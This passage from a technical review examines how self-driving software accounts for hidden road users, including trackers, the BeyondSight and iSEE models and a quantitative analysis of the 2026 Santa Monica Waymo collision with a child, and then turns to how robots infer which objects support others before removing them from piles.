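Wang and colleagues use as their baseline a worst-case method from Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), which assumes at every moment that a vehicle could emerge from the hidden area at the speed limit. A human driver who has watched a side road for several seconds knows that this assumption is too cautious. If both ends of a 15-metre hidden stretch have been in view for three seconds and nothing has come out, any vehicle still inside has averaged less than 5 m/s. It may be going faster now, since a vehicle that was moving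 at 0.5 m/s when the three seconds began and accelerated at 3 m/s² would have reached 9.5 m/s. The software therefore has to track position and speed together.

Wang and colleagues divide the possible combinations of position and speed into cells, each covering 0.2 metres of lane and 1 m/s of speed. At each step the software moves and enlarges every cell according to the limits on acceleration, then deletes any cell whose position has come into view. The remaining cells represent the vehicles that could still be hidden. In three simulated scenes the team released 1,000 vehicles with random positions, speeds and accelerations, and the remaining cells covered all those still hidden. Tracking one hidden stretch took less than 30 milliseconds per step on a laptop.

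The method works best on a narrow blind spot, such as the one behind a pole or a single vehicle. At the corner of a building, one end of the hidden stretch stays out of view and new vehicles can enter it unseen, so the result is the same as the worst case. Pedestrians are harder still. Wang and colleagues leave them for future work, and their rule that nothing moves backwards would not hold for someone on foot. Parked and queuing cars add another difficulty, because a person can get out of one into a gap that the sensors have already seen empty. (A person whom the sensors detected before she went out of sight is a different case, because the system already has a track to keep.)

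### Weighing hidden traffic by its probability

Other methods estimate how likely a hidden road user is to be in a given place, not just whether one could be there. In *Risk assessment for autonomous vehicles in occluded areas*, Andersson and Hellring (2025) place imaginary road users where a map suggests that real ones could emerge, predict their routes, and, for each square of a grid, estimate the probability that one of them will reach it within a set time. A planner can then avoid the squares with the highest risk without treating every square as occupied.

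The probabilities can also come from a neural network. *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (Christianos, Karkus and colleagues, 2022) describes one trained on nuScenes, the driving dataset that Waslander extended. The network estimates which hidden areas are occupied from the movements of vehicles that the sensors can detect. For instance, if a truck ahead has stopped for no visible reason, something may be blocking its way. A second network then generates likely paths out of the occupied areas. The planner multiplies the penalty for a collision on each path by that path's probability and adds up the results.

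The team scored each plan afterwards, combining collision risk with lane-keeping, effort and distance from the goal. They used open-loop tests, which compare the output with a recording, and closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. The table shows how much worse the plans scored than those of a planner that was told where every hidden vehicle was.

| Planner | Open loop, all scenes | Open loop, critical scenes | Closed loop, all scenes |
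|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model of hidden traffic | +8.92% | +5.97% | −0.85% |
| Hidden traffic ignored | +0.31% | +8.03% | +0.02% |

In most scenes hidden traffic made no difference to the best plan, so the learned model's extra caution was unnecessary and lowered its performance. In the critical scenes, where a hidden vehicle mattered, it did better than a planner that ignored hidden traffic. The closed-loop differences are too small to conclude much from, particularly as the learned model scored better than the planner that had the ground truth about hidden traffic. An average over all scenes is a poor guide to safety here, because a planner that ignores every hidden road user can score almost perfectly on it.

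Wang and colleagues object that methods which weigh risk against other goals cannot guarantee safety. If the estimated probability of a collision is low enough, the planner will choose a smoother ride despite the risk. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that a child runs out from behind a van. A single car may never encounter this, but a fleet that passes a million vans a day would encounter it about ten times daily. The estimate may also be wrong if conditions change, for example when a school opens on the street, whereas a worst-case bound does not depend on estimating the probability.

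### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. The car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) past five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The car braked but hit her with its front end, near the right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

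Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, a human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at contact, so the figure of under 6 mph comes only from Waymo.

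The official accounts differ on where the child came from. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says she ran from behind a double-parked SUV towards the school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's account describes a queue of traffic instead. The difference matters because planning software designed to allow for pedestrians only from behind parked vehicles might not allow for one coming from a queue.

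NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The agency asked Waymo to explain how its cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a 9 November report on a separate investigation, mentioned the inquiry but gave no outcome. The NTSB is also still investigating and has not determined a probable cause.

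The stopping condition gives a rough estimate of how close the car came to avoiding her. Assuming a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking of 7 m/s² and contact at exactly 6 mph (2.7 m/s), the car covered 7.6 × 0.2 ≈ 1.5 metres before braking began and another (7.6² − 2.7²)/(2 × 7) ≈ 3.6 metres while slowing to 6 mph. It therefore travelled about 5.1 metres between the moment the girl became visible and the moment it hit her, and needed about half a metre more to stop. Given the same 5.1 metres, a car that started at about 16 mph would have stopped just short of her.

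| Delay | Braking | Speed at contact | Distance available | Highest starting speed that avoids contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 7 m/s² | 6 mph | 5.1 m | 16.1 mph |
| 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 6 mph | 7.4 m | 16.3 mph |
| 0.2 s | 5 m/s² | 6 mph | 6.6 m | 16.0 mph |
| 0.2 s | 7 m/s² | 3 mph | 5.5 m | 16.8 mph |
| 0.2 s | 7 m/s² | 10 mph | 4.2 m | 14.3 mph |

The assumed delay and braking hardly affect the answer, because the same values determine both how far away the girl was when she appeared and how much room the car needed. The speed at contact affects it more, and investigators have not yet confirmed that speed.

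A faster car would have hit her much harder. With 5.1 metres available, a car travelling at 20 mph would have hit her at about 13 mph, and one travelling at 25 mph, the speed limit at that spot, at over 20 mph. At 15 mph the car would have stopped about 0.6 metres short of her. The crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car may have kept to that limit inside the zone, since gentle acceleration of about 0.9 m/s² after the boundary would have brought it to 17 mph.

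This calculation treats the girl as a fixed obstacle, but she was moving, and the car took about 0.9 seconds to reach her. She came from its left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her even without stopping fully. Brakes also take time to build up force, and a car that had driven more slowly since the corner would have been further back when she ran out. The 16 mph result therefore does not show what speed would have been safe.

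A planner has to choose the car's speed in advance because it cannot predict when the child will appear. At 17 mph, the clearance rule for a child running at 3 m/s requires 2.2 metres between the car's path and the queue. A two-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres on each side, plus any room the queuing cars leave in their own lane. If the total clearance was 1.5 metres, the rule would have limited the car to about 9 mph.

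### The cost in speed

Few passengers would accept slowing to 9 mph past every line of stopped cars. Christianos and colleagues call worst-case plans "prohibitively conservative" for dense urban traffic, and Andersson and Hellring warn that driving too cautiously can cause accidents because other drivers don't expect it. The delay depends mostly on how much of the route has blind spots. Slowing from 30 to 15 km/h for 20 metres beside a single van adds 2.4 seconds. On a street with parked cars along its whole length, the same rule doubles the journey time.

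Some of this caution comes from discarding what the sensors saw earlier. Wang and colleagues compared their method, which uses those earlier views, with the worst-case baseline in two simulated scenes. A car approached at 10 m/s, either to merge into a main road or to cross a junction where a slow vehicle on the road to its right blocked the view. The earlier views ruled out nearly all hidden vehicles within about 3.5 seconds in the merge and 2.5 seconds at the junction. The car braked less and kept a higher speed overall than under the baseline, with the same guarantee. These results show that a worst-case rule can allow higher speeds than its simplest version does, but two simulated scenes with hidden vehicles are weak evidence for city streets full of pedestrians.

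Another reply is to plan for gentle braking but keep hard braking in reserve. Wang and colleagues report that Naumann, Königshof and colleagues (2019) let the car cross at a comfortable speed where traffic data show that a hidden vehicle is very unlikely, provided the car could still stop by braking hard. The car then brakes hard once in a hundred crossings instead of gently at every one. With ten metres of clear road and a 0.2-second delay, a car limited to gentle braking of 2 m/s² can travel at 21 km/h, while one that can brake at 7 m/s² can travel at 38 km/h. The car is still guaranteed to be able to stop, because the probability of a hidden vehicle affects only the passengers' comfort.

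Gassmann and colleagues suggest that conservative RSS settings might make a car more useful in some scenes with hidden traffic. A plausible reason is that slowing early can save time, since the car can keep rolling until its view opens up, while a car that brakes late may have to stop and start again.

None of these replies helps much with a child who steps out of a queuing car 1.5 metres away. There the developer has to choose between a very low speed and some remaining risk of contact, and can at least calculate what that risk involves. If the car goes on only when its front can pass before the child arrives, and otherwise brakes, the highest possible speed at contact is

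√(*v*² − 2*a**v*(*w*/*u* − *t*)).

With 1.5 metres of clearance and the values used above, a car travelling at 15 km/h avoids contact. The highest contact speed is 10 km/h for a car travelling at 20 km/h, and 21 km/h for one travelling at 30 km/h. A developer could reasonably accept different contact speeds for an empty industrial road and for a school street at half past eight. The requirement should state the highest contact speed the developer will accept, along with the assumed running speed, clearance, delay and braking, so that others can check the choice.

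## Keeping hidden road users in the vehicle's model of the scene

The speed rules for blind spots cover people the sensors have never detected. If the sensors detected a pedestrian before a van hid her, the software can also estimate where she is now from her last position, speed and direction. Many published trackers discard this information in less than a second, and the usual way of training neural networks has a similar effect.

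### How a tracker creates and deletes tracks

*Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps that a typical tracker repeats for every frame of sensor data. The tracker first predicts where each tracked object should be, commonly with a Kalman filter, which combines a forecast of movement with noisy measurements and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. It then compares the predicted boxes with the boxes the detector has just found, pairs those that overlap best, and rejects pairs that barely overlap. Finally, it uses each matched detection to correct the corresponding track and moves any unmatched track to its predicted position.

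A detection that matches no existing track starts a new one, which many trackers treat as tentative until further detections confirm it. Trackers usually delete a track after it has gone without a match for a certain number of frames in a row.

*Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that a track can go unmatched because something blocks the view of the object or because the object has left, and that the track should be deleted only if the object has left. A tracker can't distinguish these cases by counting missed frames.

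A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s along the far side of a parked five-metre van is hidden from a waiting car for about 3.6 seconds (5 ÷ 1.4). A tracker that runs at ten frames per second and deletes a track after five missed frames will delete hers after 0.5 seconds, when she has walked 0.7 metres. The software then has no record of her for the remaining 3.1 seconds.

Developers choose this limit. Wang, Chen and colleagues put the typical limit at fewer than five frames, whereas *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* (2024) allows 20. At ten frames per second, 20 frames last two seconds, which is still too short for the van. The duration of a frame limit also depends on the sensor's frame rate. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give 30 frames per second as a rate for object detection on a small drone,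 and at that rate five missed frames last only 0.17 seconds. Fitting a faster camera without raising the frame limit therefore shortens the time the system remembers a hidden road user, so a requirement should give the limit in seconds.

Deleting the track also slows the car's reaction when the pedestrian comes out. The tracker treats her as a new object, and one detection gives her position but usually not her velocity. If it waits for three detections before it confirms a track, it adds 0.2 seconds at ten frames per second, and a car travelling at 10 m/s covers two metres in that time. This delay belongs in the *t* of the stopping condition. (The Tempe software had a different fault, since it discarded a woman's earlier positions while she was in plain view. The Cruise software, which lost a woman it had tracked until the impact, came closer to this one.)

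Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often deleting a track too early causes identity switches, in which a tracker gives a new track to an object that already had one. They used the validation part of the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of 20-second driving recordings. The CenterPoint tracker made 2,891 identity switches with vehicles, and 2,890 of them followed an early deletion. Their own tracker, which never deletes a track, made 114.

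Never deleting tracks is easier in a 20-second recording than in a car that drives all day, because old tracks accumulate. Immortal Tracker also outputs only tracks with a detection in the current frame. It can recognise the pedestrian when she reappears, but a planner relying on its output would receive nothing about her while she was behind the van. The team withheld hidden tracks so they would not count as false positives, which are predicted objects that are missing from the reference labels.

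### Why trained networks drop hidden people

End-to-end driving models may have no deletion counter, but their training data can still cause them to drop hidden road users. Developers who train on nuScenes normally remove every labelled box that contains no laser returns. Waslander's team found that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes produce no sensor returns at any given moment, including many close to the car.

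Suppose a network still outputs a box for a child after she has gone behind a van. The labels have no child there, so training treats the box as an error and makes such boxes less likely. The network is not penalized for leaving her out. The standard nuScenes score also counts the box as a false alarm, so a developer who picks the network with the best score may pick one that leaves out hidden people.

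### BeyondSight and its labels for hidden road users

BeyondSight, which Waslander's team published in July 2026, changes both the network and the labels. It extends SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model that represents each road user as a query, a list of numbers that the network revises from frame to frame. BeyondSight revises the queries in three decoding stages:

1. The temporal prior decoder carries each query forward from the previous frame, using earlier movement and no image data. An image without the child therefore cannot erase her at this stage.
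2. The observation decoder adds new queries and compares them all with the current camera images. Its training uses only visible road users, so it does not have to find people whom the cameras cannot see.
3. The posterior fusion decoder takes the more confident of the two versions of each road user, refines it, and estimates whether that road user is visible. Its training includes hidden road users.

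The result goes to the prediction and planning modules. The planner is the same as SparseDrive's. The extra stages increase the number of parameters by less than 5% and slow the system from 6.1 to 6.0 frames per second.

The new labels, called nuScenes-Permanence, add about 396,000 boxes to the original 932,000, an increase of about 42%. About 266,000 of these are existing nuScenes boxes without sensor returns, which the team kept instead of removing. The team added another 119,000 by extrapolating road users' paths after the last sighting, and 11,000 by interpolating between two sightings.

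The team tested the reconstruction method by masking visible road users and comparing the reconstructed paths with the real ones. The average error was 0.14 metres for gaps of up to two seconds and 1.11 metres for gaps of four to six seconds. In the longer gaps, one in ten reconstructions was off by more than 3.2 metres.

### What BeyondSight's scores mean

Waslander's team scored detection by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a system for finding objects and penalises false alarms. The scorer ranks the predictions from most to least confident. At each point in the list, it calculates precision, the share of predictions so far that match a real object, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the mean precision across levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of these averages over classes such as cars and pedestrians, with 1 being a perfect score.

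SparseDrive scored 0 on hidden road users, and BeyondSight scored 0.249. Their scores on visible road users were almost equal, at 0.415 and 0.421. The team also ran an ablation, which adds or removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. Each row in the table includes the additions above it within the same set of labels. Planning error is the average distance between the planned path and the path the recorded car took.

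| Training labels | Network | mAP, hidden road users | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | SparseDrive | 0 | 0.61 m |
| Standard | + temporal prior | 0 | 0.60 m |
| Standard | + posterior fusion | 0 | 0.61 m |
| Extended | SparseDrive | 0.021 | 0.61 m |
| Extended | + temporal prior | 0.126 | 0.58 m |
| Extended | + posterior fusion | 0.194 | 0.56 m |
| Extended | + supervision on hidden road users | 0.213 | 0.55 m |
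| Extended | Complete BeyondSight | 0.249 | 0.54 m |

The extra stages did not help when the network was trained on the standard labels, and the new labels alone helped very little. Adding memory to a network is therefore unlikely to make it keep hidden people in its model of the scene if it is still trained on the standard labels.

BeyondSight finds more than half of the road users who have been out of sight for less than four seconds, but most of its predictions of hidden road users are wrong. Its score of 0.249 is not the share of hidden road users it finds.

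| Time out of sight | Hidden road users it kept | Predictions that matched no hidden road user |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 s | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 s | 35% | 98% |

Many of the wrong predictions may have had low confidence, so a planner could give them little weight. But a planner that treated every prediction as a real person would slow down mostly when no one was there.

The evidence that BeyondSight prevents collisions is weak. Over the whole validation set, the collision rate fell from 0.08% to 0.07%. The set has roughly 6,000 samples (150 scenes of about 20 seconds, sampled twice a second), so the difference is about one sample or less.

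Waslander's team also selected 600 samples in which a hidden, moving road user would come within 12 metres of the car's planned path in the next four seconds. On these samples, the planning error fell from 0.64 to 0.56 metres and the collision rate from 0.163 to 0.08. The paper gives no unit for the collision rates. If they are percentages, as in its main results, they correspond to about one sample and half a sample out of 600, a difference that could easily be chance. (Half a sample is possible because the rate is averaged over several planning horizons.) If they are fractions, they correspond to about 98 and 48 samples, which is hard to reconcile with the five or so collisions that SparseDrive had in the entire set.

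All of these planning scores come from open-loop tests, so they cannot show whether a car running BeyondSight would brake in time for someone who stepped out.

The reference labels also have limits. About a third of the added boxes are reconstructions, some of them from a forecasting model the team adapted from SparseDrive. Where a road user was almost stationary or the forecast had low confidence, the team used simple equations of motion instead. BeyondSight also builds on SparseDrive, so the two could make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake would count as correct. The scoring also allows more error the longer someone is hidden. By the team's formula, a pedestrian who was walking steadily at 1.4 m/s and has been hidden for 3.6 seconds gets an extra tolerance of 1.7 metres, which could be the distance between standing behind the van and standing in the lane.

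Finally, the team reports that predictions drift when a hidden road user doesn't move as expected, and that the system sometimes keeps people in its model after they have left for good. The labels do not cover sudden stops and turns behind an obstacle, such as when a child runs along the pavement, stops behind a van and then turns into the road.

### From PermaTrack to iSEE

Earlier research on tracking hidden objects relied on labels that would be expensive to collect on real roads. Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *iSEE*. PermaTrack (Tokmakov and colleagues, 2021) and TCOW (Van Hoorick and colleagues, 2023), which tracks objects through containers and behind obstacles, both learned from labels that gave the positions of hidden objects. A simulator can supply such labels because it stores the position of every object, but a recording from a car often cannot.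 A later tracker, RAM (Tokmakov and colleagues, 2022), needs boxes and identities only for visible objects. It uses the places where objects reappear to learn how they move while hidden.

iSEE, published in October 2026, learns from video without any labels. It divides a scene among a fixed number of slots, each of which should follow one object. When a slot's match with the image near the object's last position falls below half of its earlier peak, the software treats the object as hidden. It then freezes the slot's record of what the object looks like, so that the van's appearance cannot overwrite the pedestrian's, and continues to update the position. It resumes normal updates when the match anywhere in the image rises above 90% of its peak. The part that updates the position learns only from where objects reappear.

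Paudel and colleagues tested iSEE mainly on LA-CATER, a set of computer-generated videos in which simple shapes hide one another, and cones cover a target and sometimes carry it away. The table gives the percentage of frames with a hidden target in which the predicted box overlapped the true one, averaged over several low overlap thresholds. Paudel and colleagues also call this measure mAP, but it is not comparable with BeyondSight's mAP.

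| Camera | How the target is hidden | iSEE | RAM | Last visible position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Behind an object | 80.5 | 73.8 | 57.8 |
| Static | Inside a container | 84.2 | 86.7 | 56.8 |
| Static | Carried in a container | 78.7 | 81.0 | 41.9 |
| Moving | Behind an object | 54.4 | 83.2 | 51.4 |
| Moving | Inside a container | 51.6 | 87.4 | 32.2 |
| Moving | Carried in a container | 46.3 | 81.1 | 13.6 |

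iSEE nearly matches a tracker trained on labels when the camera is static, but with a moving camera it is hardly better than assuming that a hidden object has stayed where it was. Cameras on cars usually move, so the moving-camera results in the lower half of the table are more relevant to driving.

The choice of test cases also affects these numbers. In 550 of the 695 usable static-camera cases, the target barely moved while hidden, so a system that assumed nothing moves would have done well. The team kept only 50 of those cases, along with all 145 in which the target moved further. Tests of cars on hidden pedestrians need a similar selection, or the score will mostly reflect how the car handles people who stand still.

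On KITTI, a set of real driving videos, iSEE assigned a car to its original slot after 48.4% of occlusions, compared with 29.0% for the system it builds on and 87.1% for RAM. The team found only 39 such occlusions, all of cars and none longer than 2.2 seconds, so the test doesn't show how well these systems would track the pedestrian who spends 3.6 seconds behind a van.

Paudel and colleagues also sort iSEE's failures by type. A slot can attach to another object that looks similar, or resume normal updates too early and switch to a different object while its own is still hidden. The predicted position can move in the wrong direction, move while the object stays still, or stay still while the object moves. Sometimes the slot was not on the target when the occlusion began, or the box was too small to count as a match.

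For a car, these errors have different consequences. If the pedestrian stops halfway along the van but her predicted position keeps moving, the planner places her at the far end and may treat the near end as clear. Developers could therefore test each type of error separately, with dummies that stop, turn back or swap places with someone in similar clothes.

### Forgetting a person and braking for one who has left

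The longer a tracker keeps hidden people in its model of the scene, the more it will include people who have already left. The pedestrian behind the van may have climbed into it or entered a house, and the car would then keep slowing unnecessarily. Removing hidden people sooner doesn't guarantee a smooth ride either, because a tracker that repeatedly creates and deletes objects can make a car stop and go, as Menezes and Campbell (2026) warn in *A Semantic and Occlusion-Aware GM-PHD Filter*.

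The first section proposed that the vehicle keep a person's track until its sensors have viewed every place she could have reached. On a street with doors and parked cars, the sensors may never view all of those places. At 4 m/s she could be 40 metres away after ten seconds, so the rule also needs an estimate of how likely she is to still be nearby.

Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection*, use an existence probability, which is the probability that a tracked object is really there. Let *r* be this probability and *p* the chance that the detector would find the pedestrian if she were there. After a frame without a detection, Bayes' rule gives a new value of

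*r*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *r* *p*).

Suppose *r* starts at 0.95. In open view *p* might be 0.9, and three consecutive missed frames reduce *r* to 0.66, then 0.16, then 0.02. Behind the van *p* is zero, so *r* stays at 0.95 however many frames pass. The tracker can therefore drop a false detection on an empty road within 0.3 seconds and still keep a hidden pedestrian, whereas a fixed limit on missed frames cannot do both. When the car draws level with the van and the pavement behind it comes into view, *p* rises again, and the pedestrian's track disappears quickly if she has gone.

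The method depends on a good estimate of *p*, because small errors accumulate from frame to frame. If the software sets *p* at 0.05 when the van in fact blocks the view completely, *r* falls to 0.75 after 36 frames. Krejčí and colleagues calculate *p* from the other tracked objects that might block the view, and average over the uncertainty about where those objects are and whether they exist. Some earlier methods used a single best estimate of each object's position, as if it were exact.

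People also leave without being detected, so *r* should fall slowly even while *p* is zero. The filter Menezes and Campbell use includes a survival probability for this purpose. If a hidden pedestrian has a 5% chance of leaving each second, *r* falls from 0.95 to 0.79 by the time she would have passed the van, and to 0.20 after 30 seconds.

The planner can then weigh the two errors against each other. Let *s* be the chance that she steps in front of the car if she is there, *H* the harm of hitting her and *B* the cost of slowing down. If slowing prevents the collision, it is worthwhile when

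*r* *s* *H* > *B*.

If *s* is one in a hundred and *H* is 10,000 times *B*, the car should slow whenever *r* exceeds 1%. At the same rate of departure, *r* takes about 90 seconds to fall to 1% if the view stays blocked, but the tracker in the van example deleted her after half a second. These values of *s*, *H* and *B* are only illustrative, but a developer who sets a deletion limit implicitly makes the same judgement.

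The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well *r* is calibrated. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if it gives each of 100 hidden pedestrians a 20% chance of still being there, about 20 of them should be. Waslander's team states that BeyondSight's internal representations are not calibrated probability distributions. Calibrated scores could make even its many wrong predictions useful, because a 10% chance of a child behind a van is a good reason to slow down.

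To check calibration, a developer needs to know who was behind the obstacle. Recordings from a second car or a roadside camera could show this, and Waslander's team recommends datasets with several observers for future work. Checking only the people who later reappear would leave out everyone who went indoors. The system would then seem to drop people too soon, when it might be keeping them too long.

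Even a well-calibrated tracker will eventually delete someone who is still behind the van. The sensors still can't see that space, so the planner should then return to the speed limit it uses to allow for people the sensors have never detected.

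## Planning robot actions around what holds objects up

When a robot removes an object from a shelf or pile, anything resting on that object loses some of its support. The planning software must therefore identify what the object supports before the arm moves. Cameras give only indirect evidence of this, because the surfaces where two objects touch are hidden from view.

### Centre of mass, support and friction

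An object stays at rest if the forces on it cancel and do not turn it. Gravity acts as if all the object's weight were at one point, its centre of mass. The object's support polygon is the area a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all the points where the object touches whatever is beneath it. On a level surface, the object stands if its centre of mass is above its support polygon, and tips over otherwise.

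A dinner plate 26 centimetres across can overhang a shelf by up to 13 centimetres before its centre passes the edge. Suppose the plate weighs 600 grams and someone puts a 200-gram apple on the overhanging side, 10 centimetres from the centre. The combined centre of mass moves 200 × 10 ÷ 800 = 2.5 centimetres towards the apple, which lowers the limit to 10.5 centimetres. A plate that overhangs by 11 centimetres stays on the shelf when empty but falls with the apple on it.

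*IMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, gives the rule that the centre of mass of each upper piece in a stack must lie within the support polygon of the base. In taller stacks, software also has to check the combined centre of mass of everything above each contact. Suppose three 20-centimetre bricks are stacked, each 8 centimetres further right than the one below. Each brick's centre is above the brick beneath it, but the combined centre of mass of the upper two is 12 centimetres to the right of the bottom brick's centre. That is 2 centimetres past the bottom brick's end, so the upper two fall.

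The same test applies when a robot pulls out a lower box. Suppose a box 50 centimetres long lies across two 20-centimetre cubes, one under each end. Measured from the left, the cubes support it from 0 to 20 and from 30 to 50 centimetres. If its contents are evenly spread, its centre of mass is at 25 centimetres. If the robot removes the right-hand cube, the support ends at 20 centimetres and the box tips. If the left-hand cube had been 8 centimetres further right, the support would have reached 28 centimetres, 3 centimetres past the centre of mass, and the box would have stayed up. A camera can measure these positions but cannot detect what is in the box, and heavy contents at the right-hand end could move the centre of mass beyond the support.

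Removing a support can also drag the object resting on it through friction. The sideways force between two surfaces can reach the coefficient of friction times the force pressing them together, and beyond that they slide. If 1 kilogram of the long box's weight rests on the cube and the coefficient is 0.75, pulling the cube out drags the box sideways with up to 7.4 newtons. This may turn or shift the box, even if it could stand without the cube.

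### From camera images to a removal order

A support graph has one node for each object and an arrow, or edge, from A to B if A helps to hold B up. The robot can safely take an object only if no arrows lead out of it. For example, suppose a pan rests half on a baking tin and half on a lunchbox, with a lid on top of the pan. Arrows run from the tin and the lunchbox to the pan, and from the pan to the lid. To get the tin, the robot has to remove the lid first, then the pan.

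Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Broadcasting Support Relations Recursively from Local Dynamics for Object Retrieval in Clutters*, build such a graph outwards from the target:

1. A depth camera records the scene as a cloud of points in space, and software divides the points into objects.
2. A neural network proposes the direction in which to pull the target with the least disturbance.
3. Another network predicts, for each neighbour of the target, whether that pull would move it. If so, the software adds an arrow from the target to the neighbour.
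4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 for each neighbour it has added, until it finds no more.
5. The robot removes an object that has no outgoing arrows, and the software checks the graph again before the next removal.

The method applies its networks only to adjacent objects because effects that pass through several objects are much harder to predict. In simulated kitchen scenes, it retrieved the target without displacing anything else in 79% of cases. When the team applied the network directly to every pair of objects, success fell to 23%. With a real robot arm, the complete system succeeded in 36 of 50 piles, compared with 23 and 15 for two earlier methods.

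Support graphs can leave out support that several objects share. *REGRAD* (2021), a dataset for training robots to grasp in clutter, deletes one object at a time in simulation and adds an edge to the graph if another object moves. Suppose three narrow blocks hold up a long box, one at each end and one in the middle. The box stays up whichever block the simulation deletes, so the graph has no edges. If the robot takes the middle block and one end block, the box falls. Rebuilding the graph after the first removal would reveal the danger.

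Two objects can also hold each other in place. Suppose a box sticks out so far from a shelf that its centre of mass is past the edge, and a cube on its inner end keeps it from tipping. If the robot takes the cube, the box falls, and if it takes the box, the cube falls. Li and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen, because it is rare and would take two arms to handle safely. Software that makes this assumption will still produce a removal order for the pair, even though neither order is safe.

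### How a missed edge drops a load

Suppose the software misses the arrow from the baking tin to the pan and treats the lunchbox as the pan's only support. No arrows now lead out of the tin, so the robot removes it first. It finds the right tin, grips it firmly and touches nothing else. But the pan's centre of mass was above the gap between the tin and the lunchbox, so the pan tips and may slide off the shelf. If it falls 1.2 metres, it hits the floor or somebody's foot at about 4.9 metres per second.

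The edge is easy to miss. A camera in front of the shelf shows the pan above both objects, but the pan might rest on either or both of them, or on something behind them. If there is a gap of even a few millimetres between the pan and the tin, the tin carries none of the pan's weight, but a gap that small can be less than the error in the depth measurement. *Support Relation Analysis for Objects in Multiple View RGB-D Images* (2019) also notes that support can come from any direction, as when a book leans against its neighbour, so software that looks only for objects underneath will miss some edges. The paper's method merges several camera views into one graph of contacts, which helps when a contact is hidden from only one side.

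Not all published graphs represent support. In *Obstruction reasoning for robotic grasping* (2025), an edge means that one object blocks another from the camera's view. The robot looks straight down into a bin, where an object that hides another often lies on top of it. When a camera faces a shelf, a jar may block the view of a tin without resting on it, and a pan may rest on the tin without hiding it. A developer who moves such a system from bins to shelves would have to check whether its edges still indicate which objects bear weight.

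### Ways to work out what supports what

If the software knows the exact shape and position of every object, it can calculate the forces directly. *Robotic Grasping from Classical to Modern* (2022), a survey, notes that this approach also assumes the objects are convex, meaning they have no hollows. Bowls and mugs are not convex, and a home robot seldom has an exact model of everything in a cupboard.

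*Collapse and Collision Aware Grasping for Cluttered Shelf Picking* (Pathak and Muthusamy, 2025) avoids the need for exact models by simulating an approximate copy of the scene. The software finds the cardboard boxes in a single colour and depth image and recreates them in a physics simulator. It then removes the target box in simulation. If other boxes start to move, it resets the scene, tries removing the first box that moved, and continues until it finds an order in which nothing collapses.

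They compared this planner with a rule that always takes the highest box first. They tested each combination once on a real arm with a suction gripper.

| Task | Stack | Physics simulation | Highest box first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract one box | Orderly | 43 s, 2 boxes removed | 88 s, 4 boxes removed |
| Extract one box | Irregular | 75 s, 3 boxes removed | Failed |
| Clear the shelf | Orderly | 116 s | 98 s |
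| Clear the shelf | Irregular | 110 s | Failed |

Eight trials are too few to estimate a failure rate. Pathak and Muthusamy also tested both planners on 2,500 photographs, and the simulation-based planner's success rate was 43 to 61% higher. But they scored these plans in simulated scenes built from the same images, so the test could not reveal errors in the reconstruction.

A single image doesn't show how far back each box extends, so the software runs the simulation ten times with random depths. If one in ten plausible depths leads to a collapse, ten runs will miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a 95% chance of finding it would take 29 runs. The simulation also gives every box the same density and friction, so it can't account for a box that is full of tins or slippery.

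Trained networks such as the one Li and colleagues use do not need a model of each object, but they depend on the scenes in their training data. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are trained on far more varied scenes but still predict stability poorly. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025) tested whether such models could predict if simulated stacks of two to six objects would stand. No open-source model exceeded 60% accuracy on 888 examples, and guessing would give about 50% if the answers were evenly split.

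Extra training helped a model only on images like those it was trained on. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) trained a model for 10,000 steps on images of block towers. The model then judged 94 to 97% of similar images correctly, depending on the training method, but only about 60% of real photographs of block towers. A developer who tested it only on similar images would greatly overestimate how well it could judge a real shelf.

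Tran, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Obstruction Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Grasping in Clutter*, treat a vision-language model's answers as uncertain evidence. Their software asks the model whether each object blocks another, corrects the model's confidence using labelled examples, and combines the result with depth measurements and estimates of the hidden parts of each object. It then considers the most likely graphs of which objects block which, weighting each by its probability. The robot acts only if the best option is likely enough to be right, and otherwise defers.

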